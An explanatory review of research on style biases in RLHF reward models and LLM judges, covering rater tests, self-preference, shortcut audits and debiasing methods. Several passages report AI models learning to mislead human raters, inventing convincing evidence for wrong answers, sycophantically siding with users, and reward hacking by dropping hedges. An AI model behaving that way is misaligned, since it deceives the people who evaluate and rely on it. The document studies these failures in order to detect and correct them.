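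The raters worked at least as hard on the programs the model wrote after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

Much of the change was in content rather than fluency. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics. Its programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The study is evidence that approval can rise without answers becoming more correct, but not that a smooth style caused the rise.

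### A partial replication that failed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems they found by examining the study's code. The training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, and according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. As a result, the model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could score only how plausible an argument sounded.

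When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original setup, the model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little.

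One version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team defending the setup as realistic. The team says that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and that a reward model without the passage imitates a person who has no time to check a long document.

That defence fits some real situations, such as a rater who judges a legal summary without opening the contract. It doesn't justify treating the results as typical of RLHF, especially since most of the passages were too short for even an honest model to answer. But the replication covered only the test with the Arena reward, one of three, and didn't repeat the human study. The programming test had a milder version of the flaw, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut short, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained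 most of the test's effect.

Raters accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, and the design is still useful for testing others. To apply it to a chatbot's style, an evaluator could put questions with known answers in longer conversations and compare how many wrong answers people accept from each version of the model.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This differs from the share of wrong answers that are accepted, which matters when comparing studies. If people accept 70 of 100 wrong answers and 90 of 100 right ones, they accept 70% of the wrong answers, but only 44% of the answers they accept (70 of 160) are wrong. In the paper's experiment, where the AI was right half the time, explanations that only supported the AI's answer misled people most often, and explanations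 that gave an answer's merits and drawbacks misled them least. The experiment didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it doesn't replicate Wen's result.

### Expert rubrics against preferences

Questions with known answers cover only part of what people ask chatbots. For open-ended work, an expert rubric might help raters look past a good first impression. Yang and colleagues compared rubrics with ordinary preferences on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting an email to a client about the terms of a deal. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by asking for different degrees of depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. Then 51 practising lawyers either scored the answers with a rubric written by legal experts or chose which of two answers they preferred.

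| | Rubrics | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer scored higher or won (ties count half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations make the gap look larger than it is for a single judgement. Each correlation pools all the lawyers' judgements on a task, so even a modest tendency to prefer the better answers can put just three levels in the right order. The rubrics did badly partly because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. A lawyer may see that one memo shows better judgement even if both mention every required clause.

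The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so the lawyers could have picked it by length alone. To test how much this mattered, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent answer but had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it. The excellent answers won 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the same comparisons before the rewrite.

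The researchers split the original advantage into a part associated with length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$:

$$0.703=0.5+Q+L,\qquad 0.437=0.5+Q-L$$

This gives about 13 points for $L$ and 7 for $Q$, so about 66% of the original 20-point advantage is associated with length. If the two answers were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time. The estimate of the remaining share, about 34%, is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 57%.

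Yang and colleagues caution that the test does not distinguish a bias towards length from a preference for better content. A longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker answer to reach a word count may have improved it. The calculation also assumes that extra length helps excellent and weaker answers equally. Still, the test shows that the success of the preferences in the main experiment depended heavily on the better answers being longer.

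It doesn't show that rubrics would have done better, because the lawyers judged the lengthened answers only by preference. A different rubric might also have matched the intended levels more closely. Even a weak rubric can show which requirement an answer missed, which a vote can't. But experts are expensive. The researchers valued the lawyers' 242 hours at about $48,500. A rubric for a conversation would also need criteria that don't apply to single answers, such as whether the chatbot noticed that the user had changed their mind.

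### Testing the raters

Every measure that involves human judgement depends on raters giving roughly the same answer when they see the same item twice. An evaluator can test this by mixing repeated items in with new ones, ideally days apart so that raters don't remember their first choice. When an item is a pair of answers, swapping their positions the second time also shows whether raters favour one side of the screen.

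Suppose a rater chooses the same answer both times in 80 of 100 repeated pairs. Someone guessing at random would do so in about 50. If the rater has a firm preference in a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses in the rest, then

$$0.80=k+\frac{1-k}{2}$$

so $k$ is 60%. In the other 20 pairs, the rater chose the same side of the screen twice. If that was the left side in 17 of them, the rater probably has a habit of choosing left.

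*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports such inconsistencies in two public datasets. In one, the same person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

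Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise. Raters' demographics, ideology and other characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, which makes it hard to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

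The filtered verdicts may still have been wrong. Someone who rates nearly every request at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may have kept severe raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

Consistency checks also miss the problem that matters most here, which is a rater who always picks the more polished answer, whatever its content. They also miss two raters who consistently take "helpful" to mean different things, such as "informative" and "comforting". Testing for these problems requires answers with planted mistakes, as in the two-by-two design, or interviews about how raters understand the instructions.

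Another test is to show raters the answer they rejected as if they had chosen it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes 200 such swaps with 50 people. Some who missed the swap gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer, which suggests that raters can make up their explanations afterwards. But others who missed it gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that the first choice was meaningless.

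### Whether LLM judges solve the problem

An LLM judge can read every message of a long conversation at little cost, and its results don't depend on which users click a feedback button. But it can be biased, including toward answers it wrote.

Counting how often a judge picks its own answers can mislead, because those answers may be better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared each judge's verdicts with the combined verdicts of three other models. For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against a Llama model's. The three outside judges gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 54.5%, so Qwen wasn't favouring itself.

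Other judges did favour their own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers a win rate 18.7 points higher than the outside judges did. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same "attractive" style, the gap fell to 7.2 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, rewriting in a humorous style reduced the gap from 8.4 to 5.9 points. Across the four models for which Chen and colleagues describe the change, rewriting removed roughly 30% to 60% of the measured self-preference.

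Style therefore seems to explain part of self-preference, but two weaknesses make the figures less certain. The outside judges are also language models and may share the same preferences, although they agreed with human raters on 74 of 100 test comparisons. The researchers checked that the rewrites kept their meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts, a method that could easily miss a lost hedge or a changed date.

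A weak judge can also seem biased just because it judges badly. If a small model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time but it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time, and this method will measure a self-preference of 42 points. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5 0.5B had a gap of 41.7 points and the 14B version only 2.1.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also suggests that simple measures overstate self-preference. On a set of mathematics problems, a corrected calculation lowered the estimate for one Qwen model from 46.6% to 18.9% and for a large Llama model from 29.4% to 4.4%. Some self-preference remained in all three Qwen models tested.

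Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced judges' preference for their own answers. But the preference returned when the researchers removed the differences in style more thoroughly. Judges may therefore also recognise, or agree with, the content of their own answers.

### Whether training gives judges a taste for predictable writing

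Preference training could narrow a model's judgement along with its writing. If so, a model acting as a judge would reward the familiar phrasing it had learned to produce and give no credit to fresher writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, September 2026) tested this with two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Versions from each stage of training wrote very short stories, and each version judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family.

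The writing did become more predictable. The researchers measured the probability an outside model assigned to each successive token. By this measure, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than the base model's for OLMo-2, and about 24% to 25% less surprising for Zephyr.

When the researchers asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. But they used only ten writing prompts, so the preference could have grown by up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

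This result is reassuring about one worry, but only for two families of small models judging fiction. It doesn't rule out a preference for predictable prose among the judges, since OLMo-2's base model already leaned slightly that way before the training that the study examined. It also doesn't test self-preference, because no judge read its own family's stories, and predictability is not a measure of cadence.

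Training did make the judges worse in other ways. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was "more creative", the trained judges became more sensitive to length and, by the final stage, to the order of the stories. They also failed a test in which one story was the other with its words scrambled. One Zephyr version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Every judge passed when asked which story was better. Evaluators should therefore test a judge on obviously ruined answers, using the exact wording of the question they plan to ask in the evaluation.

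The researchers also tried to make pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Asking the model for improbable stories didn't make them less predictable. Making its word choices more random did, but some of the stories stopped making sense. A judge that preferred the predictable story in such a pair might have chosen it for its coherence.

### Judging spoken answers

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested how the volume, pace and emotional tone of a voice assistant's answer affect AI judges of speech quality, changing one feature of a recording at a time. Five AI judges compared pairs of recordings, and 15 people judged a smaller set of 60 pairs. The table shows how often each group preferred the first version, with ties counted as half.

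| Comparison | AI judges | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Louder or original volume | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Richer or more concise wording, same meaning | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy or neutral delivery | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad or neutral delivery | 40.3% | 21.7% |

The judges liked richer wording much more than people did, and the people's slight preference for it could have been due to chance. The judges didn't prefer concise recordings that the researchers had lengthened with silence or repetition, so the extra wording mattered more than the extra time. The judges also slightly favoured a happy voice, while people preferred a neutral one. A developer who trained a voice assistant with these judges could end up with one that is wordier and more cheerful than its users want.

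Judges and people both preferred the louder of two otherwise identical recordings, so comparing their preferences would not have revealed the effect of volume. Developers can prevent this effect by setting all recordings to the same volume before anyone judges them. They can't rely on the judges' written explanations to reveal it, because Huo and colleagues found that these rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict.

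## Finding and removing style shortcuts in reward models

If the better answers in a reward model's training data often had headings, the model may learn to reward headings. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts people's choices but isn't the reason for them. To find shortcuts, a developer can count features in the training data, check how well those features alone predict people's choices, and then test the reward model on counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of answers that differ only in one feature.

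### Counting features in the training data

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often raters chose an answer with a given feature when the other answer lacked it. They used 2,500 examples from Skywork, a public collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When only one answer was structured, for instance as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

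A reward model trained only on these counts would give structure a bonus of $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, about 0.64, and jargon a bonus of about 0.18. It can learn these bonuses whether raters liked the lists themselves or the content that came with them.

Counting also misses any feature that no one thought to count. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find features automatically. For each pair of answers, it converted both into lists of numbers representing their meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and broke the difference down into a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length was held constant.

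In votes from Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In another dataset, Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points. An informal tone helped answers on Arena but hurt them in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. A developer who pools such datasets may train a reward model on contradictory signals.

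How developers generate answers affects which preferences they can measure. The answers in PRISM came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Those in Community Alignment came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differed more in content. Developers can therefore limit the influence of style before collecting any votes. Movva's method can check whether this has worked, although a program that compares meanings could easily miss a difference in cadence.

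The same count is worth doing on the tests developers use to approve a reward model. *UNMASK* (2026) ran an automatic search for shortcuts on RewardBench2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better answer. In one of its six parts, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer. A reward model that scored long, formatted answers lower could do well on that part without judging their content.

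### Predicting choices without reading the answers

The next step is to train a predictor that is given only the length of each answer or the name of the model that wrote it. If this predictor predicts people's choices about as well as the reward model does, the reward model's accuracy doesn't prove that its scores depend on content.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation*. They studied a dataset in which people watched a video clip and chose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and each pair came from two different models. The table gives scores on 1,625 pairs with a clear choice. The score is close to percentage accuracy, and random guessing would give about 50.

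| Predictor | All pairs | Descriptions of similar length | Pairs won by the model that usually wins less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Writing model only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and writing model | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge that reads the text | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge with text, video and audio | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

A predictor without access to the text of the descriptions nearly matched judges with seven billion parameters. The judges weren't told which model had written each description, but they could have inferred it from the style, since a simple word-counting classifier identified the writer 99.5% of the time. The writers' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, so identifying the writer was enough to make a good guess about which description would win.

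The last column covers 552 pairs in which the person chose the description from the less successful model. The trained judges did much worse than chance on these pairs because they usually chose the more successful model's description. Access to the video improved their accuracy slightly on these pairs, but it made no detectable difference on descriptions of similar length.

People may still have chosen for good reasons. They had watched the video, and a model that wins 79% of its comparisons may describe emotions more accurately. The researchers also trained a judge with separate parts for content, length and writing model, and forced the content part to be uncorrelated with the other two. The content part alone scored 50.5, about the same as guessing. The judge could have learned nothing about content, or removing the correlations could also have removed real quality differences between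 the models.

One solution for chatbot data is to compare two answers from the same model, so that the model's characteristic style can't predict the winner. Developers who need to compare different models can balance the data so that each model in a pairing wins equally often. They should also report a reward model's accuracy separately for pairs in which relying on style would pick the wrong answer.

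### Testing the reward model on matched pairs

The last step of the audit is to change one feature of an answer and compare the reward model's scores with people's judgments. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used RATE's double rewriting to have GPT-4o write two versions of an answer, one with more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork data.

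The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. For both vagueness and jargon, the models' choices differed from people's in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and their choices differed in only 12.6% of the pairs. Across all five features, the average rate of disagreement was 39.4%.

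The correlation between a response having more of a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. So people slightly disfavoured these features on average, while the model clearly favoured them.

This implies that training can create a style preference that raters don't share. Suppose experts write the best answers in the training data and also use the most jargon. Raters who choose these answers for their expertise also end up choosing jargon, so the reward model learns to reward both. When two answers differ only in jargon, raters have no reason to prefer the one with more, but the reward model still scores it higher. Hiring less biased raters wouldn't prevent this, because the preference doesn't come from rater bias.

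The comparison has some weaknesses. Different people judged the matched pairs and made the choices in the training data, so part of the gap may be a difference between raters. A feature is also easier to notice when it is the only difference between two responses. Finally, the majority verdicts were often narrow. The agreement rate for length implies that only 14 of 89 verdicts were unanimous, so some of the models' "errors" on length are disagreements with a 2–1 vote. For vagueness, where the three judges were the researchers, 56 of 98 were unanimous.

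Another problem with the structure result is that the paper's appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the pairs did not test structure properly.

### Teaching the model with counterexamples

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the answer with the feature loses, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. For jargon, they took pairs in which neither answer contained any, used GPT-4o to add some to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Adding 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, sometimes with extra pairs from Chatbot Arena, reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench2, hardly changed.

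| Feature | Change in how often the model chose the version with more of it | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 points | −17.0 points (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 points | −3.4 points (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 points | +3.8 points (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 points | +4.7 points (−5.4 to 14.9) |

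The repair produced clear improvements only for vagueness and jargon. It reduced how much the models rewarded every feature, which helped only where they had rewarded it too much. They had already rewarded structure about as much as people favored it, and sycophancy somewhat less, so the repair overcorrected and moved the models further from human preferences on both.

The new examples make overcorrection likely. The added feature, such as a list, appears only in the losing answer, so the reward model can learn to penalise it instead of ignoring it. A developer could balance the examples by adding the feature to the chosen answer as often as to the losing one. GPT-4o also rewrote only the losing answer in each new pair, so the reward model could have learned to penalise GPT-4o's writing habits too. Having GPT-4o rewrite both answers would help.

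Even a well-balanced repair can remove something useful. A list may help a reader follow instructions, and a specialist may need a technical term. *RewardExplainer* (2026) shows how this could also happen with features that nobody listed in advance. It generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and used them to identify six possible shortcuts, including polished or prestigious language, needless elaboration and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning against the shortcuts improved three reward models on two tests of bias. But a reward model that learns to give numerical uncertainty lower scores could discourage honest forecasts such as "a 30% chance of rain."

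People also differ in how much of a feature they want. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of the raters in the Community Alignment dataset preferred paragraphs to lists, while most strongly preferred lists. Removing the average preference for lists from the reward model would serve neither group. The researchers learned each rater's taste for lists from up to 16 of that rater's conversations, which slightly improved predictions of the rater's other choices. They suggest limiting such personalization to harmless matters such as formatting, because learning users' political tastes could create echo chambers.

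### Removing a direction inside the model

A reward model represents an answer internally as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, and computes the reward from it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for the pattern in these numbers that goes with a feature. To find the pattern for length, they averaged the lists for long answers, averaged those for short answers to the same questions, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives a direction, $\mathbf{p}$. Projection then removes the part of each answer's representation that lies along it:

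$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{h}-\alpha(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The product $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ measures how much of the feature the representation contains, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to remove, with $\alpha=1$ removing all of it.

Suppose a reward model represents each answer with two numbers and computes the reward by adding half the first to the second. A long answer is (3, 4) and a short one with the same content is (1, 4), so their rewards are 5.5 and 4.5. If only the first number reflects length, $\mathbf{p}$ is (1, 0). Projection turns both answers into (0, 4), and both get a reward of 4. But if the first number also reflected how complete an answer was, the model could no longer use it to reward completeness. Real models use thousands of numbers, and a single direction can mix several properties.

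Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems to test the method on five reward models. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words on average). The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one.

| Reward model | Ordinary correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after projection |
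|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but it scored longer answers higher, so it looked accurate when the correct answer was padded. The four newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to score a wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Projection reduced the bias in both directions, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was small enough to be chance.

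On RewardBench2, the newer models' rewards still rose with length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. These models may penalize padding but reward the extra content that long answers often have. Padding makes a solution worse to read, so some penalty is reasonable, but it shouldn't be large enough for a wrong answer to outscore a padded correct one.

Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Projection reduced this penalty to nearly zero. The repaired models still tended to score direct answers higher than hedged ones when they had ranked the answers correctly without hedges, and lower when they had not. The remaining difference in scores therefore carried some information about whether the answer was right.

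A stronger projection can remove such information. In another test, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and the answer's correctness. Full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where projection at half strength left it unchanged. The same projection can therefore remove mostly bias from one model and mostly useful information from another.

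### Sycophancy and a liking for particular models

Projection did not fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that the reward models got right on their own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Projection could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The models represent agreeing with a correct user and agreeing with a mistaken one in similar ways, so a single direction doesn't separate them.

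The researchers also found signs that reward models score the writing of some language models higher than that of others. They measured how predictable each answer was to a particular model and subtracted the median for nine other models. The difference shows how typical the answer is of that model's style, because text that all the models predict well scores close to zero. Across 4,800 answers, the absolute correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1. For some individual models, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative.

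Such a bias could distort both training and evaluation. A chatbot whose natural style the reward model favours would score higher from the start, and training would push other chatbots towards that style. But the correlation doesn't prove that style causes the higher reward. Some of the ten models write better answers than others, so an answer typical of a good model may also be a good answer. Fein and colleagues argue that one direction could not remove this bias, because the style is entangled with the content and varies between prompts. Trying to remove it could therefore also remove the reward for what the better models do well.

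### Penalising length

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to repair, so style shortcuts have to be corrected in the training. DPO measures how much more likely the model has become to write each answer, then compares the chosen answer with the rejected one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that because an answer's log probability is a sum over all its tokens, training encourages longer answers if the chosen ones are usually longer.

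*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a length penalty known as R-DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the change in an answer's log probability since the start of training and $L$ its number of tokens. A penalty of $\alpha$ per token changes the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins to

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\beta(\Delta_{\text{chosen}}-\Delta_{\text{rejected}})+\alpha(L_{\text{chosen}}-L_{\text{rejected}})]}}$$

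The size of each correction depends on $1-P$. At the start of training both changes are zero, so $P$ is 50% in ordinary DPO. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, $P$ starts at 73% if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, because length explains part of the rater's choice, and at 27% if it is 100 tokens shorter. The correction is therefore almost three times as large when the chosen answer is the shorter one.

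Another method, SimPO, divides an answer's log probability by its number of tokens, so extra tokens no longer add up to a larger score. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the influence of length on the probabilities differently, and reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter. But *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that over repeated rounds of training, R-DPO and a simple length penalty shortened answers only to a limited extent, and less than its own method, which tries to keep the mix of preferences from drifting.

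All these methods treat length as separate from content. If raters chose a longer answer because it mentioned an important exception, the penalty makes the model learn less from that choice. A short answer can be just as polished as a long one, so the penalties leave the influence of cadence and confidence unchanged or even strengthen it.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, saw this happen in ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model, subtracting up to 8 reward points per 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times.

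| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have thought the penalty had worked. The researchers argue that dropping hedges was an easy way to raise the score, because hedges take up tokens and reward models score them poorly. They call this reward bias substitution, because removing one bias strengthened another. The experiment doesn't fully explain why trivia accuracy fell, and shorter answers may also have left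 the model less room to reason.

Sycophancy could in principle rise in the same way. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore favour answers that side with the person, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

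### Reducing AI-like style after training

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and change the finished chatbot. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, first checked whether post-training causes the recognisable style. They had models from before and after post-training continue the opening of a human text at a similar length. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 9.2% of the continuations from models before post-training and 98.5% of those from models after it. The two versions received differently formatted prompts, which explains part of the gap. With identical prompts, the detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher after post-training in the three model pairs tested.

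Their repair, PASTA, applies projection to the chatbot itself. The direction it removes is the difference between the model's average internal representations before and after post-training, and 25 examples are enough to estimate it. Removing this direction while the model writes lowered Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 percentage points for 7 of the 11 models, while removing random directions hardly changed it. But on versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, the rate fell by only about 6 points, so the style may not lie along a single direction in every model.

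The direction also captured some of the improvements from post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the altered texts less fluent and less relevant than the ordinary ones, though still better than those from before post-training. This judge may itself favor polished prose, but in a small test with 60 comparisons, people also found the altered texts less fluent, though not less relevant. Some of the altered texts lost detail or ignored the requested format, and a few became incoherent. A low detection rate is a poor target by itself because bad writing can also evade detection.

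*Antislop* (2025) suppresses a list of individual phrases, some of which it found over 1,000 times more often in AI text than in human writing. When a model produces a listed phrase, the program goes back to where the phrase began, makes that beginning less likely and has the model generate again from there. Banning single tokens would be much cruder. If the model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" would also ban other words that begin with that token. A second version of the method trains the model to avoid the phrases without the program's intervention.

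Suppressing a phrase can also remove useful meaning. "It's not just X, it's Y" is a tiresome habit in most answers, but it can be the clearest way to correct a user who has noticed only half of a problem. The model may also switch to another phrase with the same rhythm, as GPT-6-sol did when its revised papers replaced one kind of contrast with another. Neither PASTA nor *Antislop* changes the reward model, so further training against it could bring the style back.

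### Checking whether a repair worked

Many fixes look successful because researchers test them on a fixed set of answers, while a chatbot in training keeps producing new ones. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts that trend. Across all answers to a set of general questions, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within single prompts the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, three of them with a larger bias than the original.

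The researchers also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a repair succeeded, overcorrected or strengthened another bias. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer, because the outcome depends on which answers the chatbot moves towards during training, and those may be rare or absent in the set. The same repaired reward model can improve one chatbot and harm another that starts with different habits.

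Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out these failures. Twelve showed better results after training or after selecting the highest-scoring answers, but the papers describing them did not measure the effects on other biases. The 30 included the reviewers' own projection method, which had improved the selected answers for four of five reward models.

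They recommend trying a repaired reward model on at least two chatbots from different families, either in a short training run or by having each chatbot write many answers and keeping the highest-reward ones. The developer should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. To study polish, the developer would also need to measure formatting, repeated phrases and rhythm.
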